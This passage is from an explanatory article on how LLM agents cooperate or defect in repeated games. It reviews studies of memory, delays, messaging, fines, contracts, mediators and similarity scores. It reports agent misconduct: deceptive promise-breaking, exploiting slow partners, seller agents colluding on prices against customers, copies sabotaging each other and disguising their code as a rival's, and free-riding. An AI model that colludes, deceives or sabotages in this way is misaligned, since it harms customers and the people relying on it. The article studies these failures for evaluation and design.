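| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 82 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 85 |

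The first two columns of figures fit the theory well. Cooperation was much lower in every model without history, and a single visible round raised it to 99 per cent or more. The low cooperation without history depended on the agents' written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues had them answer without writing out their reasoning, they cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time even with no history.

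The curse in the title is that cooperation tends to decline as the record grows. Across four games, it declined in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only two of the seven models cooperated less, and GPT-OSS-20B accounts for most of the drop. The decline was more common in the other three games. In one of them, a public goods game with the same payoffs as the example of the three code reviewers, GPT-OSS-120B contributed 75 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds, but only 4 per cent when it could see 80.

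Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to old defections that stay in the prompt. One defection provokes another, and a long record keeps both visible for many more rounds than a short one. This would explain why five models were unaffected in the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated in practically every round, so a longer record only added more cooperation. It may also explain why groups did worse, since retaliation in a public goods game hurts members who had contributed.

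Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, which used a related trust game, the researchers still showed the models 80 past rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the record, not its length, had reduced it. In the second, they retrained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. When the retrained model was shown 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game. The second test is weaker evidence because 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

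Designers have to decide what an agent should remember. A short record lets agents forgive past defections, but it can also make them forget that a partner defects persistently. A summary that separates isolated slips from repeated exploitation might let agents forgive without losing track of persistent defectors, though the experiment didn't test one.

### Slow replies

Delay weakens retaliation by giving a defector more time before the other agent responds. If B takes k rounds to react instead of one, A gets T for k rounds, and the condition for grim trigger becomes

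δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In theory, longer delays always make cooperation harder. With the standard payoffs, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.87 when the delay k is 5, and at least 0.97 when k is 20.

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, found a different pattern. Pairs of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 agents played for 60 seconds and could change their choices every second. The payoffs T, R and P were 5, 3 and 1 points. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own reward, and the prompt mentioned the communication delay without suggesting that anyone exploit it. The researchers ran ten trials at each delay and measured behaviour in the last 20 seconds.

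Joint cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Joint defection hardly changed. Exploitation, where one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell. One agent took its partner's slow response as a sign of "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and then defected.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the U shape by combining two effects. A longer delay makes defection more tempting, but it also means that fewer exchanges of defection and retaliation fit into the same time. A simple simulation with these two effects produced a similar curve. The agents' personalities also mattered, as the prompts described all of them as highly agreeable and they often returned to cooperation soon after defecting.

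Cooperation may have recovered at long delays partly because of the experiment's design. Agents could see only the last 15 seconds of history, so at a delay of 20 seconds an agent could no longer see its own defection when the retaliation arrived. A 60-second trial also allows only about three replies at that delay. Slowing agents down further to get more cooperation would therefore be unwise. The drop at moderate delays is more useful, because it matches the theory and shows that agents may exploit a slow partner without being told to.

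### Agents that can talk

Messages can help agents recover from mistakes in a repeated game, even though they don't change the payoffs. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), pairs of Gemma-3-12B agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents didn't know that each game lasted 30 rounds. The program reversed an agent's choice in 10 per cent of cases.

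In one game without messages, two agents were told only to maximise their own payoff. First one and then the other returned to cooperating while its partner was still retaliating, and by round 20 both had given up and defected until the end. In theory, tit-for-tat players who make mistakes have the same problem. In a game with messages, a similar pair defected together for two rounds, agreed to stop, and mostly cooperated from then on. Across all the games between such agents, the chance of returning to cooperation after joint defection was 9 per cent without messages and 22 per cent with them.

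The results depended on whether agents kept their promises to cooperate. Agents with no instruction to deceive broke about 1 per cent of these promises, while agents told to deceive broke 84 per cent. In the two-player game, deceivers did poorly because their partners stopped cooperating with them. In a four-player public goods game, the others couldn't exclude a deceiver from the benefit. A lone deceiver playing with three agents told to be benevolent earned 3.8 points a round without messages and 7.1 with messages.

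Anthropic describes a worse result from its own repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their total reward. Anthropic presents this as an example of conformity among copies of one model. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the theory. If the agents knew which round was the last, the theory predicts simultaneous defection near the end. If they didn't, they may have moved together to the equilibrium in which everyone defects. Anthropic gives no payoffs, match length or cooperation rates, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

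In another Anthropic experiment, agents cooperated to keep prices up at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. A seller could gain in the short run by undercutting the others, but all of them would lose from a price war. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Any price cut would have been visible there at once, making it easy for the other sellers to retaliate.

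## Which changes to rules or payoffs make cooperation pay?

Retaliation deters defection only if agents meet again and recognise each other. Otherwise, deterring defection requires changing the payoffs or the rules of a single round.

Suppose the test server's operator fines any agent that floods the queue by taking f changes an hour off its count. An agent that floods then gets 5 − f if the other agent holds back and 1 − f if the other floods too. An agent that holds back still gets 3 and 0 in those two cases. Holding back is the dominant strategy when f exceeds both T − R and P − S, which here means a fine of more than 2 changes an hour.

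The operator could instead require an agent that floods alone to give t changes to the agent that held back. This lowers T and raises S by the same amount, so t must also exceed 2. A bonus for restraint, like the one Yadav and colleagues gave to senders, also works if it exceeds 2.

| Change | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Fine of 1.5 | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | chicken |
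| Fine of 2.5 | 2.5, 3, −1.5, 0 | Harmony |
| Transfer of 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 1, 1.5 | chicken |
| Transfer of 2.5 | 2.5, 3, 1, 2.5 | Harmony |
| Bonus of 2.5 | 5, 5.5, 1, 2.5 | Harmony |

If a fine or transfer deters both agents from flooding the queue, nobody has to pay it. But the operator has to pay the bonus, which is worth 5 changes, every hour that both agents cooperate.

An operator that monitors imperfectly needs a larger fine to deter flooding. If it catches a flooder with probability d and wrongly fines a restrained agent with probability e, the fine has to exceed 2/(d − e). An operator that catches half of all flooding and makes no mistakes needs a fine above 4. If it also fines a restrained agent one time in ten, it needs a fine above 5, and each restrained agent loses more than half a change an hour on average to wrongful fines.

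The fine must also reduce something the agent's payoff includes. An agent whose payoff counts only tested changes has no reason to avoid a fine in dollars, even if its principal would mind paying it.

### Promises between agents

Agents could create the transfer themselves. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.5 changes for holding back. If both hold back, the payments cancel out, while a lone flooder pays 2.5. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with the same payoffs as the shared API credits (1, 0, −1 and −2). Joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium if each agent promises 1 unit for the other's cooperation.

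However, an agent may gain more by making a different promise. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies players who can each make binding promises of payment before a game, without the other's consent. On the test server, A can promise B slightly more than 1 change for holding back, and then flood the queue. B holds back, because it would get only 1 by flooding too. A keeps almost 4 changes, compared with 3 if both hold back.

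A promise from B to reward A's restraint doesn't prevent this, because A can cancel it by promising to pay the same amount back. B can do the same to A. The server handles at most 6 changes an hour, so they can't both get nearly 4, and therefore no definite pair of promises is stable.

A gives up slightly more than P − S through the trick and gains T − R, so A benefits only when greed (T − R) exceeds fear (P − S). This fits the two prisoner's dilemmas that Jackson and Wilkie compare. Unilateral promises can't secure cooperation when the payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and −1, where greed exceeds fear, but they can when the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, where the two are equal. *CoopEval*, which cites this work, is therefore too sweeping when it states that such promises won't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

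Unilateral promises can even lower the total payoff in a game that would have gone well without them. Geffner and colleagues describe a game of chicken in which the total is highest when the first driver swerves. That driver promises to pay the other 20 units in that case. Swerving would now be ruinous for the first driver, so it goes straight and forces the other to swerve. This raises the first driver's payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers the total from 3 to 2.

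Requiring consent solves the problem. If either agent can void all the promises before play, B can reject A's one-sided offer and both go back to flooding the queue for 1 change each, so A has no reason to make the offer. Jackson and Wilkie show that a third party holding deposits can also restore cooperation, as can having three or more players, because cancelling promises made to several others is too expensive.

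Geffner and colleagues prove that making promises in small steps works almost as well as a right to void them. Agents promise only a limited amount at each step, and all must agree before the next step. On the test server, each agent could agree, in five steps of half a change, to forfeit up to 2.5 changes if it alone floods. Nobody receives the forfeited changes. T, the payoff for flooding alone, falls to 2.5, so joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. Joint flooding also remains an equilibrium throughout, and a promise of half a change is too small to overturn it. An agent that tries to manipulate the process midway therefore ends up with about 1 change instead of 3.

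Both results show that agents can cooperate but don't guarantee that they will. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove a stronger result for learning agents that can sign formal contracts. If the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium that holds up at each stage of play maximizes the group's total payoff. *CoopEval* cautions that such contracts can divide the gains very unequally.

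### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator holds back for both agents if both delegate, but floods the queue for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows agent A's payoff.

| | B delegates | B floods | B holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **A floods** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
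| **A holds back** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse for A than flooding, and it is better if B also delegates. A therefore risks nothing by delegating, whereas an agent that holds back on its own may end up with a payoff of 0. Joint flooding is still an equilibrium because A gains nothing by delegating if B floods.

These changes need different powers.

| Change | What someone must observe | What someone must be able to do |
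|---|---|---|
| Fine | who defected | lower the defector's payoff |
| Transfer or contract | who defected | move payoff from one agent to another |
| Mediator | who delegated | act for the agents, with their trust |

A mediator works better than payments when it is hard to prove afterwards who defected, but it needs control over the agents' actions. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that payments are practical on platforms that already charge agents for calls or tokens. In open-source and decentralised systems, there is often no authority that can collect payments.

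An operator can also ban an action, which is like imposing an unlimited fine. In an invented example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two companies choose the agents that will bargain for them, and one of them can also buy a tool for checking market prices. Banning the tool raises the companies' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. But the payoff of the company that loses the tool drops from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would have reason to oppose the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that such changes raise questions of fairness, and suggest requiring in some cases that nobody ends up worse off.

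### Comparing four mechanisms

*CoopEval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts across the same models and games. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every combination of the others, collecting more than 50,000 decisions.

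The four games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a public goods game with the same payoffs as the example of the three code reviewers, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, each of two sellers does best by pricing just below the other, which drives both prices down to the minimum.

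With repetition, the same agents met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, agents changed partners each round and saw the new partner's recent record and, in some cases, the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and they all voted on which to use. Agents could still decline to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

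The researchers proved that if every player prefers an outcome to a given equilibrium of the original game, any of the four mechanisms can produce that outcome in an equilibrium that holds up at every stage of play. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the longer records. Defection by everyone remains an equilibrium too, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome agents will reach.

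The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.23 | not measured |
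| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. Cooperation would have been at least weakly dominant under 81 per cent of the contracts proposed in the prisoner's dilemma and 94 per cent of those proposed in the public goods game. Mediation did less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was sound.

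Reputation was the least effective change, and giving agents more information made it less effective still. Agents usually punished partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so cooperating earned little reward. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models find contracts and mediators easier to use because these state explicitly what has changed, while under a reputation system each agent has to interpret a history.

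The selection step simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. All six models began with equal shares of the population, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that reliably cooperated earned more, and the population moved to almost complete cooperation.

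This is encouraging, but the simulation could only change the mix of six existing models. It couldn't produce an agent designed to exploit the mechanism, and Tewolde lists stronger and more deceptive agents among the things still to test.

Tewolde also warns against treating the ranking as final. The experiment tested one or two versions of each mechanism, and the voting procedure may have helped mediation and contracts. Reputation might have done better if agents could have agreed on what counts as good behaviour. The experiment also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost. Where enforcement is weak or expensive, contracts could easily lose their lead over repetition, which needs no enforcement.

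### Contracts that agents write themselves

More complicated tasks make contracts harder to write. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, where each move used up a chip of the matching colour. One agent held red chips and the other blue, so on many boards they had to supply chips for some of each other's moves. Each agent aimed only to maximise its own score.

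Without a contract, agents could promise to pay for a partner's later move and then refuse. The six models broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. When agents could negotiate a contract that a program carried out, their combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

Contracts written in ordinary language worked less well than automatic ones, even though a separate model decided at each move whether the agreement applied. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 46 per cent of the time with ordinary-language contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with automatic contracts. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as many further trades, apparently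 because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

On boards where only one agent needed help, automatic contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. A stronger agent that pursued only its own score would therefore have had little reason to sign. The agents always played copies of themselves in a single game, so the results don't show how contracts work between different models.

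### Talk without enforcement

If agents can't make binding commitments, defection remains dominant in a single prisoner's dilemma, even if they communicate. Communication is much more useful in a stag hunt.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested both kinds of problem. In a stag hunt among four different models, the agents never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time when each could send a single word beforehand.

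The second game was a repeated public goods game in which agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Madmoun and Lahlou ran it with four agents and two multipliers for contributions.

| Multiplier | Messages | Contributions (%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | no | 48 | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71 | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | no | 55 | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | yes | 100 | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, an agent gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping them. In this case, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that announced their willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens between agents, and higher contributions increase the total, so the loss must have come from punishment. With a multiplier of 4, an agent gets back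 exactly what it contributes, so it gains nothing by keeping its tokens, and messages led to full cooperation.

Lessons from earlier games can also harm agents. In another part of the study, Claude Opus 4.1 summarised lessons from a series of shorter games, including three-round prisoner's dilemmas, and the agents read these before playing the game with punishment. They earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 251.1 when they read bland advice instead, such as to consider the options carefully. Many agents had concluded from the short games that betrayal was inevitable, even though the new game was longer and allowed punishment.

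### Cooperating with similar agents

Similar agents may cooperate if each expects the other to choose as it does, whereas standard game theory treats their choices as independent. Suppose both agents are holding back, and A thinks that if it switched to flooding, B would switch too with probability b. A would then expect b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b changes from flooding, which is less than the 3 it gets when both hold back if b is above one half. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the same as for grim trigger, with b in place of the chance of another round.

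*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested how nine models respond when they learn how similar the other player is to them. In a prisoner's dilemma, six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a similarity score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all at the highest scores, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

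The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, much as in the calculation above. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a public goods game with more than two players.

Many models also cooperated based on meaningless scores. When told that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma generally ignored it. Even then, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent when the random score was 100 per cent. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

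When similarity scores were based on real behaviour, the results depended on the test used. Pairs of models achieved about 73 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores measured how often they agreed on moral questions, but about 2 per cent when the scores came from a very hard academic exam, on which their answers differed widely. The models also tended to overestimate their similarity when they judged it from each other's explanations.

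A similarity score can therefore produce cooperation between agents that have no good reason to expect it from each other. It is also easy to abuse, because an agent that always defects could present a false score of 100 per cent and collect the temptation payoff from a partner that believes it. A fine or an enforced contract doesn't have this weakness, because it gives each agent a reason to cooperate whatever the other is like.

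### When cooperation harms outsiders

The main objection to all these tools is that they can help agents collude. Suppose two sellers face the standard payoffs, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. If both undercut, they earn 2 between them and their customers save 6. If a contract requires a lone undercutter to pay the other seller 2.5, keeping prices high becomes the dominant strategy for both. The sellers then earn 6 between them and the customers save nothing. This outcome would score a perfect 1 on *CoopEval*'s scale, although the total for sellers and customers falls from 8 to 6.

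Jackson and Wilkie found that even unilateral promises can support collusion between two firms that compete on price. Each firm promises to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts while the rival keeps its price high. A firm that undercuts could take nearly the whole monopoly profit, but it would have to hand over half, leaving it no better off than if it had kept its own price high.

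The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment kept prices up without enforceable payments. One offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would have divided the market as well as fixed prices. Sellers colluded even without a private channel, so cutting off messages is not a reliable remedy. Anthropic doesn't report how much more customers paid, but competing sellers with identical wholesale prices would be expected to undercut one another until little profit remained.

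*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* warns that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that widespread similarity can make many agents fail in the same way at once.

Tewolde accepts the objection and argues that evaluators must determine who gains and who loses from cooperation, instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer. In the example of the two sellers, evaluators would report the customers' losses alongside the sellers' gains. Madmon and Tennenholtz similarly suggest including affected outsiders as players in the model. Tewolde also proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each tool that lists its requirements, its guarantees and the failures testers have seen.

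Some of these tools give an operator a way to prevent the harm, not just measure it. Whoever enforces a contract or runs a mediator can refuse to carry out an agreement to keep prices high. Repetition gives the operator no such control, because the sellers punish each other.

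## How can one tell whether a real system of agents is in a prisoner's dilemma?

An operator can't choose the right fine, or know whether a fine would help, without knowing what an agent gains by defecting. The four payoffs were given in the examples so far, but in a real system someone has to measure them. Agents sometimes defect when they gain nothing by it, so watching how they behave isn't enough.

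### Building a payoff table from behaviour

An agent at work rarely faces a single choice between cooperating and defecting. It makes thousands of small choices, and only their overall pattern is restrained or greedy. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore apply the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to an agent's whole policy, its rule for choosing actions.

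Researchers first train agents under different conditions to produce a range of policies. They then choose a measurable behaviour and classify policies that score below one threshold as cooperative and those that score above another as defecting. Next they pair the policies in the environment they want to study. The average payoff between two cooperative policies estimates R, and between two defecting policies it estimates P. In a mixed pair, the defector's average payoff estimates T and the cooperator's estimates S. They repeat the pairings until the averages settle.

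In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Agents learned to fire more when apples grew back slowly and hits removed a rival for longer. Most versions of the game that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no time alone. The payoff when both are aggressive (P) is therefore higher than the payoff for being peaceful against an aggressive agent (S).

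In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone. The measured payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a chicken game or a stag hunt, depending on the size of the group reward and how near a wolf had to be to receive it.

Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, even when the two games had the same kind of payoff table. Leibo and colleagues explain that defecting in Gathering requires hitting a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas cooperating in Wolfpack requires hunting together, which is harder to learn than hunting alone. So the payoff table, which shows what an agent would gain by defecting, is not enough to predict whether the agent will learn to defect.

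The table also covers only the policies that someone chose to test. Even if the defecting policy beats the cooperative one in both columns, an untested third policy might beat them both.

### More than two agents

A full payoff table for five agents, each choosing between two policies, has 32 cells. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, which plots an agent's payoff against the number of other agents that cooperate, with one line for cooperating and one for defecting. The earlier table for the three code reviewers gives the payoffs for both lines.

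Fear is the gap between the two lines at the left end of the diagram, where no other agent cooperates, and greed is the gap at the right end, where all the others do. Defection is dominant if its line is higher everywhere. If agents also earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, the game is a many-agent prisoner's dilemma. The lines compare an agent's payoffs from cooperating and defecting with the other agents' choices held fixed, which avoids the mistake of comparing a defector with the cooperators in its own group.

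Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, drew such diagrams for groups of five GPT-6 Luna agents, telling some to care about the group's total and others to care only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, where apples grow back faster if more are left nearby, defectors earned more however many others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, an agent earned more by not cleaning when the other four cooperated, but less when nobody else cleaned. So only OpenHarvest is a prisoner's dilemma. OpenCleanup resembles the shared tests that only one agent needs to run. Guo and colleagues ran each mix of agents only three times, for five trials each, so a small gap between the lines could be due to chance.

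The result also depends on how the experimenter produces cooperators. Hughes and colleagues changed the game, for example by stopping some agents from picking apples where few were left. *SocialJax* (2025) took its cooperators from agents trained on a shared reward and its defectors from agents trained on their individual rewards. If the cooperators are unskilled, the diagram shows how much reward they give up by cooperating badly, which may be much more than they would give up by cooperating well. When agents differ in their abilities or rewards, each type needs its own pair of lines, as in *Fairness over Equality* (2026).

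### When the averages are noisy

Suppose the test server's operator doesn't know the payoffs, so it scripts two agents to hold back or flood the queue and runs each pairing for 25 separate hours. The table shows how many changes one agent got through per hour. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 25.

| Payoff | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error |
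|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| R | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| P | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| S | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The averages fall in the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma, but the operator also needs to know how certain each difference between them is. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which for T − R is the square root of 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.36. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimated difference.

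| Difference | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greed, T − R | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Fear, P − S | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| Gain from joint restraint, R − P | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |

The operator can be confident that greed and the gain from joint restraint are positive. Fear could be positive or negative, so the game could be a prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

More runs would help. If the averages stayed the same over 200 runs, the interval for fear would shrink to between 0.1 and 0.5, and the operator could call the game a prisoner's dilemma. The operator would need about 175 runs of each pairing to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3.

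Large differences can be detected with far less data. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) tested two of the conditions for a social dilemma on groups of people playing a river-cleaning game. Players collected an average of 372 apples when everyone cooperated and 110 when everyone defected, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

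### Five other explanations

Agents that are not in a prisoner's dilemma can still behave as if they were. The table pairs each reason for this with an observation that would distinguish it.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The agent would gain by cooperating but doesn't know how | A more skilful agent earns more by cooperating |
| Indifference | The agent gains nothing either way | T − R and P − S are both very close to zero |
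| Impatience | Defecting pays now but costs the agent more later | The agent's own total over the whole run is higher if it holds back |
| Miscoordination | Agents want the same result but their actions don't fit together | Once they agree on a plan, none gains by breaking it |
| Incompatible instructions | The agents can't all succeed | No available agreement leaves every agent better off than fighting |

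Agents that appear to be in a prisoner's dilemma may simply have failed to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied a game in which five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 0.4 points to each of the five. Agents trained from the start in a full group ate almost nothing but red ones, which looks like defection. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. A Schelling diagram averaged over 225 episodes for each mix of agents showed that an agent generally earned more with the cooperative policy. The agents had not learned this because the training method failed to connect eating green mushrooms with a reward that came much later.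 Agents trained in gradually growing groups did learn to eat them.

An experimenter can separate a language model's skill from its willingness by letting a program take over part of the job, as Yadav and colleagues did.

The intervals for greed and fear establish indifference only if they are narrow and include zero, since a wide interval may only mean that there were too few runs. A further check is to offer a small bonus for cooperating, which should sway an indifferent agent but not one that pursues its own payoff and would gain more than the bonus by defecting.

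Detecting impatience requires measuring payoffs over both a short and a long period, as the energy reserve experiment illustrates. More patient agents don't always show more restraint. In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more. In Gathering, this was probably because removing a rival takes effort now and yields extra apples later.

Hammond and colleagues give an example of pure miscoordination. They trained one driving model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which they took to require pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither car gained by blocking the road, so agreeing on a side would have solved the problem. Language models may be especially prone to such failures.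 *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games that required coordination.

Agents that leave work to others may be free-riding, or the team may be dividing the work sensibly. When Guo and colleagues had teams of identical agents play OpenCleanup five times, fewer agents did the cleaning over time in nearly every team. Total cleaning and earnings stayed high with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, which suggests specialisation, but both fell with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two other models, which suggests free-riding. One GPT-6 Luna agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

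### Where these explanations fit in two wider accounts

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and whether cooperation is desirable. Besides miscoordination and conflict, they include collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should be competing, as the price-fixing sellers did. They treat failures caused by incompetence separately. Their conflict category also covers stag hunts and chicken, so an operator that has identified a conflict still has to measure the payoffs to know whether it is a prisoner's dilemma. The broad category is still useful because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models become more capable, while conflict may get worse.

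*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) examines the relationship between an agent and its principal, the person or supervising agent that gives it work. Problems arise when the two have different goals and the agent knows things the principal doesn't. The agent may hide what it does after receiving a task, like a worker who slacks off, or hide facts about itself beforehand, such as its real goals. Economists call the gap between what the principal wanted and what it got "agency loss".

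A prisoner's dilemma requires at least two agents whose choices affect each other, and it can persist even when nothing is hidden. A principal-agent problem can arise with only one agent, if something is hidden from its supervisor. An operator can therefore test an agent alone with its supervisor. If the agent still neglects its work, its relationship with other agents can't be the whole explanation.

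The usual remedy for hidden action is to reward results. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. With a flat wage, the miner doesn't work hard, and the owner expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to $1,433. But with several agents, this remedy can create a prisoner's dilemma. On the test server, rewarding each agent for its own results makes flooding the queue the dominant strategy.

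Rauba and colleagues also go too far in treating private information as harmless when incentives are aligned, as the failures in the hidden-profile experiments show.

### The turf war over one program

A harder case is an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a model each tried to translate the same program into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies sabotaged one another, and some disguised their code as a rival's. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model and describes the experiment as a case of incompatible goals.

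Suppose an agent's payoff is the chance that its own language is in use at the end. Only one language can win, so if fighting leaves no winner 40 per cent of the time, three equally strong agents each have a 20 per cent chance. If the only alternative is to stop and wait for a human, each agent's chance of finishing within the four hours is zero. Each agent then scores lower when all three stop (R) than when all three fight (P), so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

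But if the agents could draw lots instead, each would have a 33 per cent chance. An agent that agreed to the draw and then locked the others out might have a chance close to 100 per cent, and one that kept to the draw while the others fought would have almost none.

| Payoff | What the agent does | Chance of winning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T | fights while the others accept the draw | near 100 |
| R | accepts the draw, as do the others | 33 |
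| P | fights, as do the others | 20 |
| S | accepts the draw while the others fight | near 0 |

With the same instructions as before but a peaceful way to choose a winner, the agents are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Some agents running Claude Mythos 5 invented such a way, a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust expected to win. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions, which suggests they weren't trying to win at any cost.

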